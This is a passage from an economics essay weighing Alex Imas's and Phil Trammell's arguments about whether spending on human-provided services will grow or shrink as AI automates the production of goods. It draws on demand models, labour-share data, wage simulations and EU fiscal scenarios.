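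These are percentages of what the model predicts, and the model explains only 57 per cent of the variation in service jobs relative to manufacturing jobs. The split also depends on the demand functions. Timo Boppart used different ones and found that income and prices mattered about equally in American data. Still, there is good reason to think the income effect is large. If σ is below 1 and only prices change, people spend relatively more on services while buying relatively less of them. But in the data, when services gained on manufacturing in money terms, they usually gained in volume too, with a correlation of 0.87. Nordhaus, however, found that slow-growing industries lost ground in volume when he looked at narrower American industries, so the result for broad sectors may not hold for every service.

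An income elasticity of 1.20 can't last if services keep gaining share. Households' extra spending must add up to their extra budget, so the elasticities must average 1 when weighted by each category's share of spending. Services already make up 61 per cent of American household spending in these data, and their elasticity must approach 1 as that share approaches 100 per cent. For the Netherlands in 2000, the estimate was 1.04. At that rate, a doubling of income would raise services from, say, 70 to 72 per cent of spending. Imas's argument therefore depends on a shift within services, towards those that people want from a person.

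Many things counted as services aren't valued for being done by a human. In the American household data, services include rent, electricity and television subscriptions, and in national accounts they also include software and banking. When Comin and colleagues divided 39 economies into nine sectors, the sector with the highest income elasticity was finance, insurance and real estate. Rent doesn't explain the whole result, since the estimate for other services barely changed when they treated housing and utilities separately. But those other services still include both therapy and television subscriptions.

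### Richer households buy more labour

*The Race Between Preferences and Technology* (Hubmer 2023) measured how much of American households' spending ends up as wages. It added up the wages paid along the whole supply chain for each type of good and service, then matched the results to household surveys. Richer households spent a larger fraction of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. This pattern held after adjusting for imports and profit margins, and no single sector, such as health care, accounted for it.

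But it almost vanished when Hubmer sorted everything into only two sectors, manufacturing and services. According to his supplement to the paper, the two spend nearly the same share of their revenue on wages. The labour-intensive things that rich households favour are spread across both, so the service sector can grow without raising labour's share of income.

In Hubmer's model, economic growth raises the labour share if the goods with high income elasticities are also labour-intensive. Suppose half of spending goes to goods with an income elasticity of 1.2, where wages make up 70 per cent of the price, and half to goods with an elasticity of 0.8, where wages make up 50 per cent. The labour share is then 60 per cent. If incomes double and nothing else changes, it rises to about 61.4 per cent. Technology that reduced every good's wage share by two percentage points over the same period would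 more than cancel the gain.

Hubmer argues that something like this happened in the United States. Hubmer's 2018 draft shows that the price of equipment and software relative to consumer goods fell by about 3 per cent a year before 1982 and about 6 per cent a year afterwards. Cheaper equipment led firms to replace workers. Until about 1980, the income effect offset this and the labour share stayed roughly stable. After that, technology had the larger effect and the labour share fell, even though richer households continued to favour labour-intensive goods.

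Hubmer's finding is better evidence for Imas than the growth of services, because it tracks payments to people. But it doesn't show that buyers cared whether a person did the work, and only some of the rich households would have paid extra to have a person do it. Most of a lawyer's fee pays for human work, though the client may want only a sound contract. If AI could draft the contract equally well, the client would still spend money on law as their income rose, but much less of it would go to a lawyer.

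### Imas's model

In Imas's model, AI makes automated goods cheap, so people's real incomes rise and they spend a growing share on services with a high income elasticity. Imas expects human services to be prominent among these because the desire for things others can't have is hard to satisfy. The Baumol effect adds to the shift in spending by making human services relatively expensive. Imas regards this as good news for workers, because the sector that becomes expensive is the one that employs them. According to a summary of Imas's essay, a technical note works out the argument with the same kind of demand functions that Comin and colleagues used.

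The table applies those functions to an economy where human services start at 10 per cent of spending. In the first and last rows, their income elasticity starts at 1.2. In the last two rows, average income always buys the same number of hours of human service.

| What changes | Human services' share if σ = 0.5 | Human services' share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Incomes rise tenfold and relative prices stay the same | 16% | 16% |
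| Machine-made goods become ten times cheaper, and tastes don't change with income | 26% | 1.1% |
| Machine-made goods become ten times cheaper, and human services are a luxury | 35% | 1.8% |

Imas says that income effects caused most past structural change. But with a price change this large, prices matter more than income. When machine-made goods are poor substitutes for human services, the price effect alone raises human services' share of spending from 10 to 26 per cent. When they are good substitutes, human services lose most of their share, even though richer people have a stronger taste for them.

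We can't tell from historical estimates which column applies. Comin and colleagues found that σ across food, manufactured goods and services was about 0.3 for American households, but those categories meet different needs. Human and AI tutors are much closer substitutes, so σ between them could well be above 1.

Imas claims that spending and jobs in rich countries will move towards human services, and that these will remain a substantial part of the economy. Imas also thinks the labour share may well fall even as this happens. For example, suppose human services grow from 10 to 35 per cent of spending and always pay out 70 cents of each dollar in wages. If automation cuts wages in the rest of the economy from 60 cents of each dollar to 10, the labour share falls from 61 to 31 per cent.

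Imas goes further and says that demand for human services will stop the labour share from shrinking to zero. This holds in the first column of the table, but not in the second if machine-made goods keep getting cheaper. Imas also warns that the argument fits rich countries best, because developing countries have built their economies on making commodities for rich ones.

### What rich households buy

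Imas uses the 2022 US Consumer Expenditure Survey as evidence on tastes. Households in the top fifth by income spent about 4.3 times as much in total as those in the bottom fifth, and Imas reports that the ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. A category with a ratio above 4.3 takes a larger share of the top fifth's budgets than of the bottom fifth's. If the top fifth spent six times as much on restaurants, for example, restaurants' share would be 40 per cent larger and the implied income elasticity would be about 1.2.

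But the two groups differ in more than income. Households in the top fifth tend to be larger and have more earners, while the bottom fifth includes many retired people and students. Two parents with full-time jobs may eat out because they have no time to cook, and a robot that made dinner at home might suit them just as well. Comin and colleagues reduced the effect of these differences by studying people of working age and adjusting for household size and the number of earners, which a simple comparison of fifths does not do.

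The categories also mix human services with other things. Entertainment includes televisions as well as theatre tickets, and a family that pays university fees is buying a degree and better job prospects along with contact with lecturers. The South Korean figures for private lessons suggest that spending specifically on teaching by people doesn't always rise faster than income.

Comparing rich and poor households in the same year also leaves out the effect of new products. In 1900 rich American families kept servants and poor ones didn't, so a similar survey would have suggested that domestic service would boom as the country grew richer. Instead, households bought washing machines and vacuum cleaners, and large household staffs almost disappeared. Trammell makes a general version of this objection to Imas, arguing that new products repeatedly draw spending away from human work.

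Imas replies that history doesn't yet count against the theory. On this account, factory-made shirts and chairs displaced craftsmen because most households were too poor to pay for anything better. Imas predicts that people will turn back to human work once such goods are cheap enough. That is possible, but Americans have been getting richer for more than a century, and the record so far is mixed, as the numbers of waiters and musicians show.

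Imas also points to billionaires, who buy handmade clothes and art and eat food prepared by hand. These purchases show that very rich people still want things made by humans, but not what share of their spending goes to them. Suppose a person with 10 billion dollars earns 5 per cent a year on it, or 500 million dollars, and employs 100 chefs, gardeners and assistants at 100,000 dollars each. The staff cost 10 million dollars a year, which is 2 per cent of that income. If the person also bought a famous old painting for 50 million dollars, the money would go to its previous owner and not to any living artist.

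### How large are human services now?

Imas counts nearly 50 million American workers, about three in ten, in education, care, hospitality, therapy and local services. These sectors would account for about 30 per cent of GDP if their workers earned average pay and wages made up the same share of revenue as elsewhere.

That figure is far too high as an estimate of human-validated services, because these sectors employ billing clerks, cooks and cleaners whom customers may never meet. Even customers who meet the worker are often paying for a result. Imas predicts only that the value of these services is likely to become increasingly linked to the person providing them.

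A better estimate would count only what buyers would still spend on human work if a machine could achieve the same result more cheaply. Nobody has measured this, so the next table gives a low and a high assumption for each type of service. The figures for the arts and for health and care are approximate shares of American GDP from official data. The other three are round numbers chosen to be roughly the right size.

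| Type of service | Share of GDP | Part that is human-validated: low | Part that is human-validated: high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 1.1% | half | all |
| Care of old and disabled people | 2.4% | a tenth | all |
| Other health care | 15.6% | none | a quarter |
| Education | 6% | none | half |
| Restaurants and hotels | 3% | none | half |
| Childcare, religion, hairdressing and similar services | 2% | a quarter | all |
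| **Human-validated share of GDP** | | **1.3%** | **14%** |

The low case assumes that people would accept a machine doctor, teacher or waiter that did the job equally well. It counts only half of the arts sector, because that sector includes casinos and gyms, and only a little of the care sector, for the company that carers provide. The high case assumes that people want a person for every hour of care, including the laundry and the night watch. It also assumes they would insist on a human for half of all teaching and a quarter of all other health care. A quarter is a lot for a sector that includes drugs, scans and laboratory tests.

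Health care and education account for much of the gap between the two totals. Each extra tenth of other health care that patients want a person to provide adds about 1.6 per cent of GDP, more than the entire arts sector. Experiments on how much patients would pay for a human doctor's time would therefore narrow the gap far more than further studies of art prints.

If σ were 0.3 and all workers could move into human services, a share of 43 per cent would keep output from ever doubling. The high estimate is about a third of that, which would be about enough to keep output from rising more than tenfold. Counting every dollar spent in all these sectors would bring the share to 30 per cent, still below 43 per cent.

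## Could human services take most of the spending in a fully automated economy?

In a fully automated economy, machines could do everything people can do, and more cheaply, so the only reason to hire a person would be that the customer wants a human. Most models of automation predict that people's share of income would fall towards zero in such an economy, because machines would vastly outnumber workers. In a March 2026 essay, Trammell compares these workers to Italians, who together earn far less than the rest of the world combined.

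The comparison leaves out how much people still want what machines produce once they have plenty of it. Trammell argues that human services probably won't end up with nearly all spending, although they do in a simple example he gives.

### A mild preference can be enough

In the example, a person's welfare is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods, L is the quantity of human services and e is about 2.718. As K grows, e^(−K) shrinks towards zero, so machine-made goods can never add more than 10 units of welfare. Human services can never add more than 1. A person with no human services at all could still reach 10 out of a possible 11, so nobody in this economy is desperate for the human touch.

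What people will pay for another unit of something depends on how much welfare that unit would add, which economists call its marginal utility. Another unit of machine-made goods adds 10e^(−K), and another unit of human services adds e^(−L). Suppose L stays at 1, because there are only so many people with so many hours to sell. Multiplying each marginal utility by the quantity gives human services' share of spending:

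e^(−1) ÷ (e^(−1) + 10Ke^(−K))

Human services take 12 per cent of spending when K is 2, 52 per cent when K is 5 and 99 per cent when K is 10. At K = 10, people are almost satiated with machine-made goods. Doubling these goods again would add less than 0.0005 units to a person's welfare, while doubling human services would add 0.23. So people spend nearly all their money bidding for human services, although these provide only 6 per cent of their welfare. Even if human services could add at most 0.1 units of welfare instead of 1, they would take 89 per cent of spending at K = 10.

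Early measurements could easily miss this. In the example, the elasticity of substitution between machine-made goods and human services falls from 0.9 at K = 2 to 0.1 at K = 10. An economist who measured it at K = 2 and assumed it was constant would expect human services to take 14 per cent of spending at K = 10, when the actual share would be 99 per cent.

Human services are also a luxury in this economy. Trammell calculates that when K is 5, someone with less than 38 per cent of the average budget buys none, while the very richest spend about five sixths of their money on them. A household survey would show richer families spending a larger share of their budgets on human services, as Imas sees in American data.

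### New things to buy

The result depends on machine-made goods never adding more than 10 units of welfare. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000 making the same assumption. Their neighbours produced horses, cheese and yurts, and would eventually have enough of all three, while a song would always take as much singing as before. The economists could have concluded that nearly all spending would one day go to singers, but a thousand years later almost none does. Trammell's explanation is that people invented things that no quantity of horses, cheese and yurts could replace. Someone with a large enough herd would rather have a first car or smartphone than twice as many horses.

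To include new goods, Trammell replaces the fixed ceiling with one that can rise:

u = N(1 − e^(−K/N)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Here N is the most welfare that machine-made goods can provide with the inventions available so far. If N grows so that it always equals K, another unit of machine-made goods adds e^(−1) of welfare however many there are, the same as another unit of human services. Human services' share of spending is then 1/(1 + K), which falls as the economy grows.

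The last column of the table shows a case in between, where the ceiling rises only tenfold when output rises a hundredfold.

| Machine-made goods, K | Share of human services with no new goods | Share if N = K | Share if N is the square root of K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 33% | 43% |
| 5 | 52% | 17% | 41% |
| 10 | 99% | 9% | 46% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 1% | 99% |

The columns start at different levels because their starting ceilings differ, so the trend in each column matters more than its first value. In the last column, a steady supply of new goods keeps human services below half of spending for a while, but their share eventually rises above half. New goods keep that share small in the long run only if they raise the ceiling almost as fast as output grows.

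Trammell thinks new goods could keep appearing, since intelligent machines would do the inventing and the range of possible inventions is enormous. If new goods became harder to find, the economy could devote more resources to finding them. American spending on research and development has already risen from less than 1 per cent of GDP before 1950 to 3.5 per cent. Once machines did the research, little of that money would go to people.

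Computing shows that valuable uses for a good can either lag behind its supply or keep up with it. Computers' share of income has fallen as chips have multiplied, which suggests that people were running out of valuable uses for them. But Patel, in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, observes that an H100, a chip used to run AI, now costs more to rent than it did three years ago, even though better chips are available. Smarter AI models have given each chip more valuable work to do.

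### Coke and its rivals

Coey points out that scarcity makes it profitable to invent substitutes, which suggests that new goods will compete with human services too. Trammell's example is Coca-Cola. Its maker can limit the supply of Coke to keep the price up, much as a single union of all the world's workers could limit the supply of labour. Yet the original drink has fallen from more than 50 per cent of American soda sales in 1940 to less than 20 per cent today, because rivals developed many different drinks and made a profitable amount of each. If they had only made more and more 7Up, people would have tired of it and paid ever more for Coke.

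The Coke comparison fits a factory better than a nurse or a friend, because a new soda can replace much of what an old one offered, while a person who wants human attention may not accept a substitute. Trammell acknowledges that labour has been the great exception to the pattern, since haircuts, nursing and teaching still take a lot of it. But machines have never had anything like human minds and hands. Once they do, only being human will set people apart, and Trammell compares the appeal of that to nostalgia for original Coke or a fondness for beer brewed by Trappist monks.

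The preference for humans is clearly stronger than that for some services. Trammell accepts that even a quintillion-dollar effort might not produce entertainment that people prefer to watching Lionel Messi or Magnus Carlsen. People can also invent new human services, such as new sports and kinds of performance. Trammell answers that the abilities of the human body limit these services, while machines have no comparable limit. That is a good reason to expect more new machine-made goods than new human services, though people might still want the human services more.

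### Other things that stay scarce

If spending moves towards whatever is scarce, some of it will go to things other than human services. Machines can't make more natural beaches or ancient statues, and only a limited number of private jets can fly over a city at once. Suppose people spend 10 dollars on human services, 20 on land and other things in fixed supply, and 70 on machine-made goods. If machine-made goods became so cheap that people spent almost nothing on them, and the ratio between the other two stayed the same, human services would get about a third of spending. Imas agrees that land, energy and computing power may absorb a great deal of income.

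Some machine services could also keep their share of spending because people use them to compete. Suppose two companies are in court over 10 million dollars, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of all the legal work done on the case. Game theory predicts that each will spend 2.5 million dollars, whatever legal work costs. If AI makes it 90 per cent cheaper, each side buys ten times as much. Trammell expects similar behaviour in marketing, computer security and war.

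Such contests don't always keep their share of spending. Once lawyers on both sides have made every useful argument, more legal work can't change the verdict, so legal spending will eventually shrink as a share of the economy. But if the side with the larger force nearly always wins a war, each country has reason to keep adding to its own, and military spending could take a growing share.

Some people may also never tire of using machines for philanthropy. A donor who wants as much happiness in the world as possible might pay for machines to run happy artificial minds, and would value the billionth mind as much as the first. In Trammell's model, one such donor with enough capital could in principle drive human services' share of the economy close to zero.

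### The cost of an evening

Most human-validated services take up the buyer's time as well as money. To show why this matters, Trammell uses another version of the example:

u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^(−K)) + L

L is now the fraction of a person's time spent on human services, and N measures the quality of what machines provide. An hour with a human service is worth 1, and an hour with machines is worth N(1 − e^(−K)). Once an hour with machines is worth more than 1, the person wants no human services, even free ones. Trammell already finds most films not worth the time, and expects nearly everyone to come to prefer a driverless taxi to one with a driver. Human cooking and handmade furniture face a similar problem, because people have limited appetites and room at home.

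The switch is so abrupt because of the assumption that the tenth hour of machine entertainment in a day is worth as much as the first, whereas real people get bored. If the value of another hour were inversely proportional to the hours already spent, someone who valued machine entertainment nine times as highly as human services would still give a tenth of their time to human services. Competition for people's time would then shrink the market for human company without eliminating it.

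Some services also save the buyer time. A nanny gives parents a free afternoon, and a tailor's customer can wear the suit while doing something else. Machines could even make nearly all of a sweater and leave a person to add a single stitch, which would not make it less comfortable to wear. Trammell doubts that many people would value such a small human contribution. That seems right, since people mostly want attention from a carer or a teacher, and attention takes time to receive.

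### Owners who keep investing

Even if consumers spent most of their money on human services, those services might not make up most of the economy. Suppose total output is worth 100 dollars. The owners of machines reinvest 60 dollars in more machines, which other machines build. People consume the remaining 40 dollars' worth, and half of that is human services. Human services are then only 20 per cent of output.

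Patel asks whether an economy in which people serve one another must keep shrinking relative to one in which machines build more machines, since a barista spends part of their wages on machine-made goods but the machines don't buy coffee. It doesn't have to, because the machines' owners can spend their profits on services such as cafés. But the owners may prefer to reinvest, and Imas told Patel that if AI systems ever owned wealth themselves, there would be no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans.

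People who always want more wealth also tend to end up with more of it. If they start with 1 per cent of all wealth and reinvest enough for it to grow by 10 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 5 per cent, they will own half of all wealth after about a century, and their tastes will matter far more to the economy. Patel sees the beginnings of this in today's billionaires, who keep most of their money in their companies rather than spending it on instructors and dancers.

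Imas replied to Patel that if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted, the return on investing in more machines would fall and the rich would consume more. Falling prices can reduce the return in this way. If one robot builds a hundred in a year but the price of a robot falls by 99 per cent, the investor can afford no more ballet tickets than before. Imas also pointed out that industrialists have historically given money away, partly to win admiration, and that death ends their accumulation. Patel thinks longer lives or more disciplined trusts could weaken both limits on accumulating wealth. Imas granted that Patel could still be right if a few people who wanted wealth for its own sake became rich enough.

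Even the desire for admiration may not lead to spending on human services. Rich people buy football clubs, racehorses and newspapers at prices that the expected profits don't justify. Trammell thinks that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos founded their rocket companies partly to be admired, and that the purest form of competition for admiration is over who has the most money. Someone competing to have the most money gains nothing by hiring a large household staff.

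### The case for a large share

Imas thinks the question should be judged by jobs in education, care, hospitality and therapy rather than by performers. Customers may want a person for only one part of such a job, but if machines did the rest, that part would become the main thing they paid for. Workers could also give it their full attention, which would make the service better.

A conversation with a doctor could become much cheaper too. But if doctors charged the same hourly rate and spent ten minutes with each patient instead of an hour, patients would have to buy six times as many conversations, or much longer ones, to spend as much on doctors as before. They might do so if they had always wanted more of a doctor's attention than they could afford.

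On this broader view, the history since Mongolia in the year 1000 largely supports the economists who expected people's services to become more important. Singers still receive almost none of the world's spending, but teachers, nurses and doctors receive a great deal. However, those services, like waiting at tables, grew while no machine could do the whole job.

Another argument is based on the desire for status. Thorstein Veblen, the American economist who coined "conspicuous consumption" in 1899, thought no general increase in wealth could satisfy this desire, since nobody rises in rank when everyone gets richer.

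If every household had a machine that could make any object for free, designer shoes would no longer impress anyone, because every neighbour could have an identical pair. But each person would still have only 24 hours in a day and could not give the same hour to two customers. People who wanted to show off would therefore look for things that had taken someone else's time. A tailor who could already get any object for free would want other people's time in return, so people would keep working for one another and would still find money useful.

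In such a world, human services could take nearly all spending, but that is because the thought experiment leaves out almost everything else people might compete over. A real economy with very capable machines would still have seafront houses, old paintings and shares in companies. Owners can also show these off for years, whereas few people see a client's hour with a therapist.

People want connection even when it impresses no one. A dying person may want a companion who is moved by their suffering, not just one that recognises it and says the right words. As long as people believe machines feel nothing, better software can't meet that need. Imas suggested to Patel that evolution might even strengthen the preference for human company, because people who enjoy it are more likely to find partners and have children. That would take many generations, and Patel replied that it depends on how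 people reproduce by then. But people often get connection free, as they do family care, so a society with more leisure might have many more dinners with friends without hiring more companions.

Imas and Trammell differ most in how they interpret the spending of rich people. Imas takes billionaires' handmade clothes and private chefs as a sign of what others will want once they can afford it. In a comment on the essay, Trammell replied that nobody could have predicted the budget of an American earning $40,000 today by studying someone in medieval England with 40 times the average income, because so many new products have appeared since.

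The medieval comparison isn't quite fair, because a billionaire can buy machine-made clothes and a medieval lord couldn't. The billionaire still hires a tailor, so some demand for human work survives cheap automation, but this doesn't tell us how much would survive better machines and new products.

### Other reasons to keep people at work

People could also keep some work in a fully automated economy even if nobody preferred human services. Suppose that in a day a robot can tend 20 gardens or draft 1,000 contracts, while a person can tend one garden or draft one contract. The robot is better at both, but it drafts 50 fewer contracts for every garden it tends. Together they produce more if the person gardens and the robot drafts contracts than if they swap jobs. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in gardening.

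This ensures only that people can do something useful, not that they earn a large share of income. If each person earns a twentieth of what a robot earns and there are a thousand robots per person, people receive 0.005 per cent of the total. Trammell's Italians are likewise better off trading with the rest of the world than they would be alone, but their share of world income still falls as the rest of the world grows.

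People might also keep other jobs for moral reasons, such as sentencing a prisoner or deciding to fire a weapon. Some people would insist on a human however good machines became, but many also care about results and might accept an AI judge that made far fewer mistakes. Trammell told Patel that rules reserving legal and political decisions for humans are probably temporary, because societies that let AI make those decisions could outcompete the others.

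Such rules wouldn't necessarily keep many people employed. One judge could approve hundreds of machine-drafted rulings, and one officer could authorise the actions of many weapons. Human services would take a large share of spending only if people insisted that humans spend time on the work rather than just approve it.

Tastes may also change. People might come to admire music because a machine wrote it, if the music drew on more human experience than any one composer could have. That would weaken the case that human services would take a large share of spending. But people could also grow more attached to human work as it became rarer.

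### What would settle the disagreement

Much of the disagreement is about how far the price of machine-made goods falls as they become plentiful. If their quantity doubles, spending on them rises when the price falls by less than half, and shrinks when it falls by more than half, leaving more for other things. Statisticians can track this now for computing or robot services, but they would need to include new products as they appear, because people can tire of every existing machine-made good and still spend more on machine-made goods in total.

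Researchers also need data over time on the broad human services that Imas has in mind. They could collect it by repeating, every few years, the studies Imas proposes of what customers would pay for a person to do each part of a job. A growing human share would support Imas's view, particularly if it kept growing after new machine-made alternatives arrived.

Time diaries could test the argument that limited time will hold down spending on human services. If people who gain free time and money spend the extra hours on paid lessons, concerts and therapy, rather than on screens or with friends, time will be less of an obstacle than Trammell expects. The accounts of very rich families would show how much of their income they reinvest, and whether they compete for status mainly by hiring people or by owning things.

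On the evidence so far, human services seem unlikely to take most spending. They would have to compete with today's goods, new inventions, scarce land and the wish to accumulate wealth, and any one of these could keep their share below half. I am much less confident that their share will end near zero, because that would require inventions to keep pace with output indefinitely.

### A falling share and a vanishing share

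When N equals K, human services have 10 per cent of spending at K = 9 and 1 per cent at K = 99. The share takes 81 years to fall from 10 to 1 per cent if machine output grows by 3 per cent a year, and nine years if it grows by 30 per cent. The share tends to zero in both cases, but with slower growth human services could remain an important source of work for a lifetime.

The labour share could also settle at a low level, say below 5 per cent. Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero, but notes that most workers would have a much smaller share of income either way.

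Human services' share of spending might recover even after becoming tiny. Suppose new goods keep pace until K and N both reach 100, when human services have 1 per cent of spending. If machine output then grows another tenfold with no new goods, their share climbs to 89 per cent. Decades of decline would therefore not prove that people had stopped wanting human services, because the share could rise again once new goods stopped appearing.

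## What would happen to wages, prices and proof of human work?

In Baumol's model, tutors get a raise because they could leave to make shirts. If machines make all the shirts, tutors lose that alternative, and former shirtmakers may start offering lessons too. Tutors' pay then depends on how many people want to teach and how much buyers will spend on lessons, and it no longer has to keep up with productivity in shirtmaking.

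AI could remove the usual cause of the Baumol effect by doing the other jobs that tutors, carers and waiters might have taken. Human services could still become more expensive, but only if buyers competed for a limited number of hours.

### When more people offer the same service

Suppose displaced office workers become carers, and the hours of care on offer rise by half. How far the price falls depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price drops by 1 per cent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the hourly price has to fall by about 56 per cent before buyers take all the extra hours (1.5^(−1/0.5) = 0.44). A carer who earned 20 dollars an hour now earns about 9. Total spending on care falls by a third (1.5 × 0.44 = 0.67), even though more people work in it. With an elasticity of 2, the price would fall by only 18 per cent and total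 spending would rise by 22 per cent.

Higher incomes among buyers can prevent the fall in carers' wages. Carers would still earn 20 dollars an hour if buyers wanted 50 per cent more hours of care at the old price. With an income elasticity of demand of 1.2, buyers' incomes would have to rise by about 40 per cent for that to happen.

AI would probably raise output and displace workers at the same time. If M is the output of machine-made goods and H is the hours of human services, both as multiples of their starting levels, a CES model implies that hourly pay, measured in machine-made goods, changes by a factor of (M/H)^(1/σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. The table assumes that H rises by half.

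| Output of machine-made goods | Hourly pay if σ = 0.5 | Hourly pay if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| 1.5 times as much | 1 | 1 |
| 3 times as much | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 times as much | 44 | 2.6 |

In this model, pay falls only if hours of human services grow faster than machine output. That could happen if AI replaced many workers but was barely cheaper than they had been. Trammell told Patel that this is possible only under narrow conditions, since technology that could replace so many people would probably also make output grow very fast.

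The table somewhat overstates how well off carers would be, because they need housing as well as machine-made goods. If land stayed scarce, they could afford far more of these goods than before and still struggle to pay the rent.

Pay also depends on how easily firms can get more machines. In *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) modelled the European Union on the assumption that firms can rent as many machines as they like at a fixed price. In the main scenario, automation cuts firms' costs, firms compete for workers, and wages rise by 2.8 per cent. Wages fall in the model if the stock of machines is fixed instead.

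### Where displaced workers went

Telephone operators are a well-documented case. Imas told Patel that automatic switching already existed but replaced them gradually, between 1920 and 1940, and that they found other work at lower pay. The economists James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross studied the change city by city. They found that young women who reached working age after the switch were about as likely to have a job as young women had been before it, because clerical work and low-paid service work grew. But women who had already been operators were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paying occupations or not working at all.

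An inflow of workers doesn't always push pay down. David Autor and David Dorn studied American local labour markets between 1980 and 2005, when computers were taking over routine work. In areas that had specialised in such work, less educated workers moved into service jobs, yet earnings grew at the bottom of the pay scale as well as at the top. Demand for services must have grown along with the number of people offering them.

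Some of that demand came from well-paid professionals who were short of time. Francesca Mazzolari and Giuseppe Ragusa estimated that spending by highly skilled workers may explain a third of the 1990s growth in low-skill service jobs for people without degrees. This is only partly encouraging for human services after AI, because people who live on income from machines have time to cook and may own a robot that cleans.

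A company can also move its own staff to new jobs. Wong describes how IKEA introduced a chatbot in 2021 that soon resolved about 47 per cent of customer enquiries. The company retrained 8,500 call-centre workers as remote interior design consultants, who brought in about 1.3 billion euros of revenue. But AI can now suggest room designs too, so the new job may not last as long as the old one.

Each of these groups moved into work that machines couldn't yet do. If AI took over clerical work and design as well, many more people would have to compete for jobs in human services.

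### Can experience protect pay?

Wong's model, in which AI has no first-hand experience, gives a reason pay for some human work could rise anyway. Every task in the model combines first-hand skill, h, with general knowledge, d, and the elasticity of substitution between them varies by task.

Suppose both kinds of skill have equal weight, and a nurse with one unit of each produces one unit of output. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, output is 1/(0.5/h + 0.5/d), where h is first-hand skill and d is general knowledge. An AI with no first-hand skill produces nothing, however much it knows. If the elasticity is 2, the AI produces d/4, so it matches the nurse once it has four units of general knowledge. Only tasks with an elasticity below 1 therefore remain human permanently. As AI takes over the other tasks, pay for first-hand skill rises. But Wong finds that it overtakes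 pay for ordinary cognitive skill in the long run only if the remaining human tasks rely heavily enough on first-hand skill.

The permanence depends on AI having no first-hand skill at all. With an elasticity of 0.5, an AI with a tenth of the nurse's first-hand skill could never produce more than a fifth of the nurse's output, however much its general knowledge grew. An AI with half the nurse's skill would approach the nurse's output without quite reaching it, and one with 60 per cent would eventually exceed it. Wong's argument therefore requires AI to learn very little of what nurses know, not just less than they do.

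Wong supports this by arguing that AI's training data are "almost entirely textual" and record what experienced people wrote or said, not what they felt. But developers also train AI on images, sound and video, and an AI that talks to millions of people can learn from how they respond. Wong also cites an experiment in which consultants using GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to get the right answer on a task that combined an executive interview with company data. The result shows a weakness in a 2023 model but doesn't establish a permanent limit.

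The assumption is easier to defend when buyers care about the experience itself. A grieving person may want to talk to someone who has also lost a parent, and no training can give an AI that history. But the buyer is then paying a premium for a human rather than for a rare skill. Many people have lost a parent, so this experience would not necessarily command high pay. Willemyns points out in *At least you're likable* that social skills are partly inherited, so if buyers mainly rewarded charm, many displaced workers couldn't simply train for the better-paid jobs.

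### Who would buy the services?

Fortune (2026) sums up Imas's prediction as the middle class of tomorrow spending more like the wealthy of today. However, middle-class households can't all receive as many hours of human services as wealthy ones do now. If the average household supplies 30 hours of these services a week, it can receive only 30 hours. A rich family can employ five people full-time only because other families employ nobody.

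Workers can always buy some services from one another. A carer and a tutor who earn the same wage can each buy an hour of the other's work with an hour's pay, ignoring taxes and overheads, whether that wage is 10 dollars an hour or 100. But to buy machine-made goods or pay rent, they also need money from people who own machines or land.

Suppose machine owners receive 1,000 dollars and spend a tenth of it on human services. Workers have only their wages and spend a fifth of them on one another's services. Total wages are then 125 dollars, of which 100 comes from the owners and 25 from other workers. If the government takes 300 dollars from the owners and gives it to the workers, total wages rise to 162.50 dollars, in addition to the 300 dollars.

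Wages rise in this example because workers spend a larger fraction of their income on human services than owners do. If both groups spent a tenth, wages would be 111 dollars with or without the transfer. Ozimek writes in the Economic Innovation Group essay that redistribution would cause a surge in demand for the human touch, but that depends on whether the people who receive the money would spend more of an extra dollar on it than the people who fund the transfer. Household surveys suggest that better-off families spend more of an extra dollar this way, which is evidence against Ozimek's claim, although the very richest people reinvest most of their income, which supports it.

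Rich people may also want things that nobody can sell them. In *What Stays Scarce After AI?*, an investor's newsletter, Pearson writes that clients talk less about investing as they get richer, and that their attention is better spent on parenting, marriage and finding a purpose. They might hire a nanny or a therapist to help, but much of this takes their own time.

### Public budgets

Governments pay for much of the care and most of the teaching in Europe, so demand for these services depends partly on tax revenue. Bastani and colleagues asked whether growth from automation would make care and teaching easier for governments to afford. In 2023, EU countries taxed income from work at an average of 37 per cent and income from capital at about 20 per cent. Tax revenue therefore grows more slowly than the economy when automation shifts income from workers to owners of capital.

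In the main scenario, machines take over an extra 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and an extra 2.5 per cent in public services, which include health care, education, social work, public administration and defence. Each newly automated task initially costs 20 per cent less. The table shows what happens if governments provide as much of these services as people would choose to buy at cost, and if they provide no more than before.

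| EU result in the main scenario | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 12% | 14% |
| Growth of public services | 11% | 0% |
| Change in the deficit, as a share of output | up 0.87 points | down 1.54 points |

Almost all of the 0.87-point increase comes from the tax base. Workers' share of income falls by about 4.5 percentage points, and each point lowers government revenue by 0.174 points, the gap between the two tax rates. The rising relative cost of public services, Baumol's explanation for strained public budgets, adds less than 0.1 points, partly because wages rise only modestly in the model and partly because the model assumes that people don't want to spend a larger share of their income on public services as they get richer.

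If machines take over as many tasks in public services as in the private sector, the deficit still increases, by a slightly larger 0.92 points. All the extra income goes to owners of capital, and people want more services because the economy is larger.

Ownership matters more. If foreign investors own all the added machines and pay no tax on them in the EU, the deficit rises by 2.9 points, even if services stay fixed.

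These scenarios are not forecasts, and they assume that everyone stays employed, but they challenge Ozimek's expectation that AI-driven growth will create the fiscal space for redistribution. At today's tax rates, public services could grow by 7.3 per cent without increasing the deficit, which is less than people would want. On these figures, raising the tax on capital income from about 20 to 21 per cent would close the gap, provided that owners didn't move their capital elsewhere or invest less.

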